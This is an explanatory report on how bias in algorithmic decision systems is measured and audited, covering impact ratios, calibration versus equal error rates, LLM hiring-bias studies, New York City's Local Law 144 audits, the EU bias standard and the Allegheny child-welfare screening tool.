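Microsoft's system was nearly 94% accurate overall, but darker-skinned women, who appeared in about a fifth of the portraits, accounted for roughly 56 of its 80 errors. Checking separately by sex and by skin type would have understated the problem, since the error rate was 10.7% for all women and 12.9% for all darker-skinned people.

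The companies replaced these versions long ago, so the figures don't describe their current products. The test was also narrow. It used posed portraits and two genders, and its task was easier than recognising a particular person. Its lasting contribution is the practice of reporting errors for combinations of traits.

### The impact ratio

Auditors of hiring systems usually start with the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's selection rate. New York City requires employers to publish it. Suppose 600 men and 400 women apply, and a ranking program advances 300 men and 168 women. The selection rates are 300/600 = 0.50 for men and 168/400 = 0.42 for women, so the impact ratio for women is 0.42/0.50 = 0.84.

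Under the four-fifths rule, which US agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 counts as evidence of adverse impact. The program passes, but it would have failed if it had advanced 159 women. The rule does not account for chance. With this many applicants, a program that treated men and women alike would produce a gap as large as the one between 0.50 and 0.42 only about one time in 75, so the employer should look into the gap despite the pass. If five of ten men and three of ten women advance, the ratio is 0.6, which fails the rule, but a gap of that size would arise by chance more often than not.

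The ratio also depends on the employer's cut-off score. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues had a language model rate 801 applicants for teaching posts from 1 to 5. Black and Hispanic applicants received the top rating more often than white applicants. White applicants were more likely to be rated 4 or higher, and the groups were nearly equal at 3 or higher. The estimates were imprecise, but an employer could choose the cut-off that gave it the most favourable ratio.

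### Error rates and calibration

An impact ratio does not take into account who could do the job. Suppose the auditor somehow knows that 300 of the men and 180 of the women are qualified:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 |
| Qualified applicants who advance | 240 of 300 | 126 of 180 |
| Unqualified applicants who advance | 60 of 300 | 42 of 220 |
| Miss rate (share of the qualified who are rejected) | 0.20 | 0.30 |
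| False-positive rate (share of the unqualified who advance) | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Precision (share of those advanced who are qualified) | 0.80 | 0.75 |

The ratio is still 0.84, but the program rejects qualified women 1.5 times as often as qualified men. A system has *equal error rates* when every group has the same miss rate and the same false-positive rate.

A system's scores are *calibrated* between groups if a given score means the same thing for each group. For example, if 70% of the men who score 7 out of 10 would do the job well, so would 70% of the women who score 7. Equal precision is a rougher version of the same idea, based only on whether people score above or below a cut-off.

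All these measures except the impact ratio require data on actual outcomes, but an employer rarely finds out how rejected applicants would have performed. Auditors therefore rely on a substitute, such as managers' ratings of the people who were hired. If the substitute is biased, an unfair program can look fair when measured against it.

### A calibrated score for the wrong thing

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019) reports a case of this. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, including Mullainathan from the résumé study, examined commercial software that American hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra care, such as help from a dedicated nurse. By industry estimates, programs of this type covered about 200 million people a year.

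The researchers had the program's inputs, its scores and the patients' later medical records, data that outside auditors seldom get. They compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients at one large hospital. Patients whose scores were in the top 3% automatically qualified for consideration. At that cut-off, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8. If equally sick patients had received equal scores, the share of qualifying patients who were Black would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

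The program predicted how much each patient would cost, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. It did not use race. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of illnesses, partly because they had poorer access to care. The scores predicted cost about equally well for both groups, so an auditor would have had to check calibration against illness, not just cost, to find the bias.

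Because the researchers found the cause of the bias, they could test a remedy. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data for 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. A version that predicted both health and cost reduced the bias by 84%, measured by how many more illnesses Black patients had than white patients with the same scores. This makes the study unusually strong evidence, but the remedy was tested on past records, so the result does not show that any patient got better care.

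### Why COMPAS could not satisfy everyone

The dispute over COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, began because ProPublica and the program's maker, Northpointe, used different measures. ProPublica compared error rates. Among defendants in Broward County who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants as lower risk. Northpointe replied by comparing precision, the share of defendants rated higher risk who reoffended. This was 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants, so the rating meant nearly the same for both groups.

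Both sides' figures were correct. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), Alexandra Chouldechova showed that the figures constrain each other when groups reoffend at different rates. Take two groups of 1,000 people. In group A, 500 will reoffend (a base rate of 0.5), and in group B, 300 will (0.3). Suppose a program has a miss rate of 0.3 and a precision of 0.7 in both groups.

1. With a miss rate of 0.3, the program flags 70% of those who will reoffend: 350 people in group A and 210 in group B.
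2. With a precision of 0.7, these people must make up 70% of everyone it flags. It therefore flags 350/0.7 = 500 people in group A and 210/0.7 = 300 in group B.
3. The rest of those flagged will not reoffend: 500 − 350 = 150 people in group A and 300 − 210 = 90 in group B.
4. Group A has 500 people who will not reoffend, so its false-positive rate is 150/500 = 0.30. Group B has 700, so its rate is 90/700 = 0.13.

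As a formula:

false-positive rate = (1 − miss rate) × (1 − precision)/precision × base rate/(1 − base rate)

By ProPublica's measure, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants in Broward County reoffended. With these base rates and the miss rates and precision above, the formula gives false-positive rates of 44% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants, almost exactly what ProPublica reported.

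A developer could lower group A's false-positive rate to 0.13 while keeping precision at 0.7, but the program would then miss 70% of the people in group A who will reoffend. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the program never flags anyone wrongly. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for calibrated scores in 2016. Better engineering can reduce the errors, but as long as some remain and base rates differ, someone has to decide which measure to give up.

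### Which measure matters morally?

Supporters of equal error rates focus on the people harmed by mistakes. A defendant who would have stayed out of trouble may go to jail because of a high score, and in Broward County, Black defendants who stayed out of trouble were about twice as likely as their white counterparts to have received one. The legal scholar Deborah Hellman argued in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) that precision concerns what a judge should believe, while error rates concern how the judge should treat people. She regards a difference in error rates as a sign of possible unfairness and a reason to investigate.

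Supporters of calibration reply that a judge should not have to read a 7 differently depending on the defendant's race. They also point out that a false-positive rate can change for reasons unrelated to how anyone is treated. Suppose the police arrest another 500 people from group A for trivial offences, none of these people will reoffend, and the program gives them all low scores. Group A's false-positive rate falls from 150/500 to 150/1,000, but the program still wrongly flags the same 150 people.

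The philosopher Brian Hedden made the most discussed case against using error rates to measure fairness in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021). He imagined people in two rooms, each holding a coin labelled with its exact chance of landing heads. A program reads the labels and predicts heads whenever the chance is above one half. Its predictions are the best possible, and it ignores which room a person is in.

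In Hedden's example, a program predicts how a coin will land for each of 20 people in two rooms. In room A, 12 coins have a 0.75 chance of heads and 8 have a 0.125 chance, while in room B, 10 have a 0.6 chance and 10 have a 0.4 chance. On average, ten coins land heads in each room. Of the ten people whose coins land tails, the program wrongly predicts heads for 3 in room A and 4 in room B. The rooms also differ in miss rate (0.1 and 0.4) and precision (0.75 and 0.6). Hedden thinks the program treats everyone fairly, and he concludes that fairness cannot require equal error rates or equal precision. Calibration is the only one of the usual measures that his argument does not rule out.

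Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues objected in *People are not coins* (2022) that real defendants carry no labels. When the program scores a defendant, it judges her partly by how other people with similar records behaved. So how its mistakes fall on different groups may matter morally, even if it would not matter for coins.

Calibrated scores can still be used to discriminate deliberately, as Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel explained in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018). A lender that wants to exclude Black borrowers could ignore income and score people only by neighbourhood. If Black and white residents of each neighbourhood repay at the same rate, the scores are calibrated, yet the lender turns away Black applicants who could easily repay.

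Hedden's example shows that unequal error rates do not prove unfairness. It is less help to an auditor in practice, because nobody knows a real person's risk the way the coin's label gives it in the example, and the base rates may be distorted. "Reoffending" in Broward County meant a new arrest or charge, and police do not catch every offender equally often. A sensible auditor would report several measures and focus most on the error that does the most harm. In pretrial detention that is probably the false positive, which can put a harmless person in jail, while in allocating extra medical care it is the false negative, which overlooks a patient who needs the care.

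### Language models and the return of the matched test

Conventional ranking programs are often not given an applicant's name or sex, but a language model can read the entire application. Auditors have therefore returned to using matched applications. Gaebler and colleagues made eight versions of each of their 801 real applications, which included transcripts of video interviews. They changed names, pronouns and other clues to cover every combination of four races and two sexes. When they asked the models to identify each invented applicant's race and sex, the answers usually matched the intended ones more than 90% of the time.

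All eight models rated women moderately higher than men, and most rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than white ones. For one model, the researchers reworded the instructions, telling it to follow anti-discrimination guidelines and moving the job to a mostly white district, but the pattern persisted each time. The models are now obsolete, but the study also showed a limit of the method. Removing names and pronouns from the real applications had little effect on the impact ratios, so a model can pass a test that varies only names while other details in an application still put one group at a disadvantage.

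Later results have been mixed. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) had five models score about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned identities. Women scored higher than similar men, but Black men scored lower than similar white men, and the gaps could change an applicant's chance of being hired by 1 to 3 percentage points. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that instructions not to discriminate worked in simple tests. When they added realistic details, such as a description of the company and an order to accept only the top 10%, interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of women and Black applicants. A provider that tests only a bare prompt may therefore miss a bias that appears once an employer uses the model.

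Alexander, Li and colleagues looked beyond hiring in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (November 2026). They used a US government survey of how people spend their time to generate everyday decisions, such as whether to give a feverish child medicine or call a nurse. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 played 20 invented people from each racial, gender or political group, choosing between two actions for each person. The researchers measured the gap between the groups that chose an action most and least often. From 804 pairings of an activity with race, gender or political ideology, they collected 506 cases with a statistically significant gap.

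In one case, 25% of the "very conservative" characters filled in the census online, while everyone in the other ideological groups did. In another, every non-binary character made their own name tag instead of taking a printed one. In nearly half the cases, all 20 members of at least one group made the same choice, though they had different backgrounds and personalities. When the researchers repeated 306 of the cases on models from Google and Alibaba, the groups ranked in the same order more than 92% of the time.

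These numbers do not measure how common such bias is, because the researchers were looking for it. When a scenario produced no gap, the model could write a new scenario, up to three times. Even if the model had treated all groups alike, four attempts, each with a one-in-twenty chance of a false alarm, would have yielded up to about 150 cases. Most of the 506 are therefore probably real. But they concern how a model imagines people, not how it treats them when they apply for something. The two could be connected in a personal assistant. If the assistant assumed that a Native American user preferred informal channels, it might phone a clinic instead of booking online, leaving her with no record if something went wrong.

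Alexander and colleagues also asked 500 Americans which cases most deserved review. When different people saw the same pair of cases, they agreed only 52.9% of the time, barely more than by chance. Some judged disparities by their own stereotypes, accepting those that matched and objecting to those that didn't. One accepted that female characters would set off an alarm when a stranger came to the door, while another complained that the model portrayed women as fearful. Crowds can find cases that experts overlook, but their votes don't reliably show which cases are harmful.

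### Who chooses the measure in Europe?

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias and reduce it, but does not specify a measure of bias. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are supposed to supply the detail in standards they have been drafting at the Commission's request. In October 2025 they adopted exceptional measures to speed up the work, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The first standard to appear, described in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), covers quality management.

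The German standards body DIN lists the standard on bias, prEN 18283, as a November 2026 draft from a European working group on "engineering aspects". According to DIN's summary, it sets out concepts, measures and requirements for assessing and treating bias from data or algorithm design choices, including bias that the provider and deployer do not want according to their own specification of the system.

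According to Napolitano, the draft would require a provider to identify the groups at risk, starting from the traits on which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids discrimination. For each risk, the provider would choose a measure, justify the choice and set the tolerable error before testing. It would record all this in a "bias profile" within the system's technical documentation. The draft states that a system cannot satisfy every measure at once. It would require providers to test the data and the system's outputs, but would only recommend testing the system's effects in the real world.

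The draft therefore leaves the choice between measures to the provider. The seller of the ranking program could choose equal precision, explain why, and still sell a program that misses qualified women more often than qualified men. The provider would at least have to choose the measure before seeing the results, as with Article 9's thresholds.

Providers don't have to follow the standard, but they have a strong incentive to. Once a standard is finished, the Commission checks it against the Act and can cite it in the EU's Official Journal, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The authorities then presume that a provider who follows the standard has met the legal requirements it covers. The quality management standard reached this stage on 14 October 2026.

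*Standardised bias?*, an article on the role of these bodies, argues that leaving such questions to them raises problems of feasibility, legitimacy and fundamental rights. Engineers can work out how to calculate a miss rate, but they have no special authority to decide whether it matters more than precision. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency in how the AI standards are made (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Only providers and the authorities would see the bias profiles, and a rejected applicant would have no right to find out which measure the provider had chosen or how large a gap it tolerated.

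## New York City's compulsory bias audits

Unlike the European draft, New York City's Local Law 144 prescribes how to measure bias and makes employers publish the result. The law passed in 2021, and the city has enforced it since July 2023. It was the first law to require independent bias audits of commercial hiring software, and it remains the best-studied attempt to make bias audits a legal duty.

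### What employers must compute and publish

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* forbids employers and employment agencies to use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen job candidates, or employees for promotion, unless the tool has had a bias audit in the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the latest audit on its website before using the tool.

An independent auditor calculates the selection rate and the impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of the two. If the tool produces scores, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor may leave out the ratios of groups that make up less than 2% of the data, and must state how many people it excluded because their race or sex was unknown. The audit does not cover age, disability or pregnancy.

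Employers must tell candidates in the city that they use such a tool. Candidates can ask for another kind of assessment, but employers have to provide one only if another law requires it. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

Local Law 144 sets no pass mark for the audit, and Cooley's *NYC Releases FAQ on City’s AEDT Law* (2023) explains that employers need not take any particular action whatever the audit shows. An employer whose program advanced no women could publish an impact ratio of zero and keep using the program without breaking Local Law 144, though it would very likely be breaking other laws against discrimination.

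The audit also covers only differences between groups, so a program that was equally bad at judging everyone could have excellent impact ratios. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a reporter who tried an AI interview program, answered only in German, and scored 6 out of 9 for competence in English.

### How "substantially assist" lets employers out

The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), the city agency that enforces the law, interpreted the phrase narrowly. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way.

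The ranking program would fall under the law if recruiters read the top fifty applications and ignored the rest. If the employer instead says it gives equal weight to the program's score, years of experience and availability for shifts, it can conclude that it needs no audit, because the score no longer outweighs any other criterion. Yet if most applicants have similar experience and can work the shifts, the score will still determine who gets an interview. Two employers could therefore use the same program on the same applicants, and only one of them would have to publish an audit.

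Wright, Muenster and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024) shows how this discretion affects the evidence. About five months after enforcement began, 155 students acting as job seekers searched for audit reports and transparency notices from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13.

The roughly 95% of employers without a published report were not necessarily breaking the law. An employer might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool fell outside the definition, might still be looking for an auditor, or might have commissioned an audit and kept the result private. Nobody outside the firm can tell these cases apart. Wright and colleagues call this situation *null compliance*, in which missing documents prove neither compliance nor a violation.

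Employers also have a reason not to publish their audits. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year (though the law does not make clear whether each system, applicant or job posting counts as a violation). A discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, so an employer with a bad result may prefer to risk the fine. The published audits therefore probably overrepresent good results, which could help explain why 96% of the 386 impact ratios in the reports Wright and colleagues collected were above 0.8, the level set by the four-fifths rule.

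For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners involved with the law. They concluded that the law had not established an effective auditing regime, because it left key terms unclear, including which tools it covered, and because people disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. Auditors also struggled to get data. Most employers lease their software, so the vendor often holds the data, but the law places its duties on the employer. Sixteen interviews cannot show how common these problems were, but they suggest that even firms that wanted to comply found it hard.

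### A hundred and sixteen audits

The largest study of the audits themselves is *Auditing the Audits* (2025), by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, a team from the ACLU and several universities. They looked for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no public register and some employers replaced old reports with new ones. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and one job or type of job. About 2% of the Fortune 500, America's largest companies by revenue, had published an audit.

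In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together. The 53% is compatible with the 96% in the earlier study because each audit reports many ratios and counts towards the 53% if even one is low.

The audits were often less informative than they looked. The rules allow an auditor to use invented "test data" when there are too few real records, and 16% of the reports used it. In one, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function. In another, the test data gave every group the same selection rate. Readers can learn almost nothing from such results about how a tool treats real applicants.

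When auditors use real records, they may pool them from several employers. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted reports on HireVue's tools, and Gerchick and colleagues think these reports probably include some of the same results. Employers set their own cut-offs, so an applicant to JetBlue cannot learn from a pooled figure how JetBlue's use of the tool affects people like her.

Auditors also calculated ratios differently. A ratio to the highest group's rate cannot exceed 1, but 54% of the audits contained one that did, mostly because auditors had chosen the comparison group in some other way. Firms made large claims despite these problems. One vendor wrote in its public summary that its audit had ensured that its screening features were free of any bias, but the summary omitted the number of applicants in each group.

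### What missing data can hide

Many applicants decline to state their race or sex, or are never asked. In 83% of the audits, this information was missing for at least some people, and in several it was missing for a large majority. Auditors count these people but leave them out of the ratios.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much difference they could make. For each group, they took the number of applicants and the number selected, and supposed that everyone of unknown identity belonged to that group. If the tool had rejected all of the unknown applicants, the group's selection rate would be at its lowest. If it had selected all of them, the rate would be at its highest:

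lowest rate = selected / (applicants + unknown)

highest rate = (selected + unknown) / (applicants + unknown)

Take the 400 women of whom a program advanced 168, and the men whose selection rate was 0.50. The published impact ratio is 0.84. Now add 200 applicants of unknown sex:

1. If all 200 are women and none advanced, the women's rate is 168/600 = 0.28, and the impact ratio is 0.28/0.50 = 0.56.
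2. If all 200 are women and all advanced, the women's rate is 368/600 = 0.61, and the ratio is 1.23.

An employer that reports 0.84 could therefore be far below the four-fifths line, or could be favouring women.

These bounds assume that all of the unknown applicants belong to one group and that the other group's rate stays the same. Gerchick and colleagues accept that this is unlikely and offer the bounds as an illustration. The ratio could also fall outside them. With 600 known men, if 125 of the unknown applicants were women who all advanced and 75 were men who were all rejected, the men's rate would fall to 0.44 and the ratio would reach 1.26.

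A milder assumption is that the unknown applicants split between men and women in the same proportion as the known ones. With 600 known men and 400 known women, 80 of the 200 unknown applicants would be women. If the men's rate again stays at 0.50, the women's rate lies between 168/480 = 0.35 and 248/480 = 0.52. The ratio then lies between 0.70 and 1.03, a narrower range that still includes values on both sides of the line.

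Across the published audits, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 under the first assumption and 28% under the second. These percentages measure how many of the published figures are too incomplete to rule out a ratio below 0.8, and are not estimates of how many tools discriminate.

### Above the median

For tools that give scores, the city chose to compare how often each group scores above the median, a measure that fits few real decisions. Suppose the ranking program scores 600 men and 400 women, and half of each group scores above the median. Both scoring rates are 0.50, so the employer can publish a perfect impact ratio of 1. But if recruiters read only the top fifty applications, and 45 of those come from men, the rates at that cut-off are 45/600 = 7.5% for men and 5/400 = 1.25% for women, a ratio of 0.17.

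The measure also gives odd results when many people have the same score. If a tool rates applicants from 1 to 5 and gives most of them a 4, the median is 4. Only those with a 5 are above it, even if the employer interviews everyone with a 4. When the auditor pools several employers' records, the median is calculated from all of them, so nearly all of one employer's applicants might be above it.

Holistic AI's *Local Law 144*, a 2023 paper by Giulio Filippi and colleagues, examines the measures the city had proposed for scoring tools, including this one, and offers alternatives that depend less on how the scores are distributed and take better account of cut-offs. Holistic AI sells bias audits and would presumably profit from a more elaborate calculation, but the criticism is sound. Gerchick and colleagues, who do not sell audits, want auditors to report disparities at every point in the range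 of scores.

### One problem or seventeen

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DCWP received only two complaints about hiring tools in that period, according to Hoodline (2026).

The low number is weak evidence of how employers behave. Rejected applicants rarely know that a program scored them, and those who did know would have had trouble complaining. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that when the Comptroller's staff called 311, the city's information line, with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer.

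DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies that had published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems with the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the way companies had posted the results. DCWP had not used its own workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office. Nobody has fully investigated the 17 potential violations. But the sample included only companies that had published something, so it probably left out the worst offenders.

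The agency had some excuse. In June 2025 Vilda Vera Mayuga, then its commissioner, told the city council that DCWP was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025) describes an "education-first approach". After the Comptroller's report, the agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance.

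According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the agency agreed to carry out 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Their employer, DCI Consulting Group, conducts bias audits and so has an interest in firmer enforcement. The agency will track complaints better, and its staff will ask for demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to research why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to investigate the potential violations fully. Those refusals matter most, because a system that relies on complaints cannot find employers that have disclosed nothing.

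### A stricter agency in 2026

In 2026 DCWP got a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, and more money, staff and technical capacity from Mayor Zohran Mamdani. The law firm WilmerHale's warning to clients, *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools and other systems. In October Levine was still stressing enforcement of existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026).

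The agency does not seem to have announced any fine under Local Law 144 by the end of November 2026, so there is evidence that its capacity to enforce the law has grown, but not yet that it has used that capacity. A council bill from May 2026 would create an AI oversight office within DCWP with its own complaints portal. New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* also orders a study of how automated tools affect employees.

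### The case for a first step

Defenders of Local Law 144 can point out that almost everything known about its faults comes from documents it made public. Before 2023, nobody outside these firms could have compared 116 audits, noticed the random scores or calculated bounds for the missing data. The law also created work for auditors and let them try out methods. A stricter law might never have passed, since the city needed two rounds of public comment and two delays to settle the rules for this one.

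This is a good argument for having begun, but a weaker one for leaving the law as it is. Gerchick and colleagues propose ten changes for future laws of this kind. The main ones are:

- Employers would register an audit with the enforcing agency before using a tool, and the agency would keep every report, old and new, on one public page.
- Auditors would get more access to the system itself and examine more kinds of discrimination, including by age and disability.
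- They would report how applicants of unknown race or sex fared, and give bounds for what the missing data might hide.
- They would explain how they had combined the data and use cut-offs that resemble those of real employers.
- The agency would publish clear penalties and visibly enforce them.

A register would make a missing audit easy to see, but only for employers that admit to using a covered tool. Fixing the definition of a covered tool is therefore more urgent, though Gerchick and colleagues mention it only as a matter for further work. The city could cover any tool whose output affects who advances, however much weight the employer says it gives that output. More employers would then have to pay for audits, including some whose tools make little difference, but employers could no longer avoid an audit by redescribing their hiring process.

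Connecticut's new law, which applies to hiring tools from October 2027, draws on New York City's but requires notices instead of audits, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Connecticut courts may consider an employer's anti-bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim, which gives employers a reason to test without requiring them to publish anything.

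### The federal retreat

Local Law 144 only requires publication, so any remedy for a bad ratio must come from another law. The obvious one was the federal rule against hiring practices with a disparate impact. In April 2024 the Department of Justice's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024), which other federal agencies joined, affirmed that existing law applied to automated systems.

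A year later, in April 2025, the federal government changed course when President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. According to *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026), the government went further in a June 2026 memo, arguing that such enforcement contradicts Title VII, the main federal law against discrimination at work. Rejected applicants can still sue, because Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991 and neither the order nor the memo repeals that law.

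In New York, the change removes the government enforcer best placed to act on a published ratio of 0.6. It might also make employers slightly more willing to publish, because a bad result is now less likely to lead to a federal investigation. But private lawsuits still give employers a reason not to publish, and the lower risk of investigation gives them less reason to improve their results.

More of the work now falls to cities and states. New York City's Commission on Human Rights enforces the city's discrimination law and could use the audits as leads. In Illinois, it has been a civil rights violation since January 2026 for employers to use AI in employment decisions with a discriminatory effect, or to use zip codes as a stand-in for a protected group. Employers there do not have to publish an audit, but they can be liable for the effects an audit would have measured.

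## Measuring effects after deployment

An impact ratio of 0.84 shows how women fared under a ranking program, but not whether they would have done better or worse if recruiters had read every application themselves. To find out, an impact evaluator compares what happened after the system came into use with an estimate of what would have happened without it. Social scientists call the outcome without the system the *counterfactual*. Nobody can observe it, because the same applicants cannot go through the same month both with and without the system, so a reliable evaluation needs a sound method of estimating it.

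### Three ways to estimate the counterfactual

In a *before-and-after* study, the evaluator uses the earlier period to estimate what would have happened without the program. Suppose women got 24%, 27% and 30% of an employer's interviews in the three years before it bought the program, and 36% in the year after. Comparing the last two years suggests that the program added six percentage points, but the women's share was already rising by three points a year and would probably have reached 33% anyway. In an *interrupted time series*, the evaluator corrects for this by fitting a trend to the earlier months and measuring how far the later months depart from it. The correction fails if something else changed at the same time, such as the head of recruitment.

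A *staggered introduction* helps with that problem. Suppose five branches start using the program in January and five in July. By June, the women's share has risen from 30% to 36% at the early branches and from 28% to 32% at the late ones, which don't have the program yet. The evaluator subtracts the late branches' four-point rise from the early branches' six-point rise and attributes the remaining two points to the program. This calculation, called *difference-in-differences*, allows the two groups to start from different levels, but it assumes that their shares would have changed by the same amount without the program. If the keenest managers volunteered to go first, their branches might have improved faster anyway.

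In a *randomised trial*, chance decides which branches, recruiters or applications get the program. Any differences between the groups at the start are then due to chance, and the evaluator can calculate how large a gap chance would produce. But a recruiter who sees scores for half of her applications may learn what the program rewards and start judging the other half the same way, which would hide the effect. The result may also not hold in a city with different applicants.

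### A score for reports about children

Pennsylvania law requires officials in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, to investigate every report of child abuse. For other reports, such as neglect or truancy, hotline staff decide whether to send an investigator. These other reports made up 79% of referrals in 2017. In August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which gives staff a score to help them decide.

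Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2023), in *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, describe how the tool works. A model uses a family's records from child welfare, the courts, the jail and other county systems to predict the risk that a court will remove a child from home within two years if the county investigates. The hotline worker sees a score from 1 to 20 for the child at highest risk, but investigators never see it. For the highest scores, the tool recommends an investigation, and a supervisor must approve any decision not to investigate.

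The county hired two Stanford researchers to measure the tool's effects. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, compared about 31,000 children referred before the tool with about 34,000 referred after its full introduction in December 2016. They studied only the referrals that staff were free to turn down.

| Before → after | All children | White children | Black children |
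|---|---|---|---|
| Investigated | 48.2% → 46.2% | 43.7% → 42.9% | 53.1% → 50.3% |
| Of those investigated: further action, or a new referral within 60 days | 42.9% → 46.6% | 39.3% → 46.4% | 47.3% → 47.5% |
| Of those not investigated: no new referral within 60 days | 85.0% → 84.3% | 84.1% → 83.8% | 84.4% → 83.0% |

Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince counted a decision to investigate as accurate if the county then took further action or received another referral. By this measure, accuracy rose by 3.8 points in the simple comparison. The time-series analysis estimated an immediate jump of 10.2 points, because accuracy had been falling by about 0.2 points a month before the launch. Afterwards it fell by about 0.5 points a month. On these estimates, a little over half of the jump remained after sixteen months, relative to the earlier trend, though the change in the rate of decline was small enough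 to be due to chance.

The county also changed other practices when it introduced the score. It had required a home visit before turning down most reports about children under seven, but now required one only for children under four. Call screeners, who had mainly gathered information for supervisors, began to make recommendations. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince therefore credit the results to the tool "and associated policies", since a before-and-after study cannot separate the tool's effects from those of the other changes.

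The accuracy measure has a more serious weakness, because the same agency decides whether to take "further action". If investigators mistake poverty for neglect, the evaluator counts their mistakes as successes. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince acknowledge that nobody knows the true rates of neglect and maltreatment.

In *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County*, the same researchers, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2023), evaluated a newer version of the tool and followed children for 180 days. They added a comparison group of abuse referrals that the county must investigate whatever the score. Removals from home after an investigation fell by 2.7 points where staff used the score and by 1.5 points in the comparison group, so at most about 1.2 points of the fall look like an effect of the tool. Even that is doubtful, because the later period included the COVID-19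 pandemic and more policy changes.

### Racial gaps and overridden scores

Rittenhouse and colleagues used difference-in-differences to study race, comparing Black and white families instead of early and late branches. Before the tool, staff investigated referrals involving Black children at a rate 10.9 percentage points higher than those involving white children. The gap shrank by 2.0 points after the launch. Among referrals with the same score, it shrank by 2.7 points from 5.9. The change was largest at the top of the scale, apparently because staff investigated more of the high-scoring white families. Among investigated families, the racial gap in removals from home within three months shrank by about three points, or at least 70%.

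These estimates assume that the gaps would have stayed the same without the tool. The opioid crisis could have changed them anyway, since it mainly affected white communities. The researchers adjusted for drug use mentioned in the referrals and checked the results on removals against the abuse referrals. Two of the three researchers disclose that they built the tool. The county did not commission the study.

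Cheng and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite result by comparing what the staff decided with what the tool would have decided alone. They concluded that the tool alone would have produced a wider racial gap, and that staff narrowed it by overriding the tool. In April 2022, county officials objected to the data. The researchers repeated the analysis with the county's preferred method in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (2022), and the main result held.

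The two findings are compatible because they rest on different counterfactuals. Staff with the tool may have treated families more equally than staff without it, and also more equally than the tool would have alone. Rittenhouse and colleagues call the second comparison purely theoretical, since the tool was not designed to work without staff. It still matters to any county considering whether to make the tool's recommendations harder to override.

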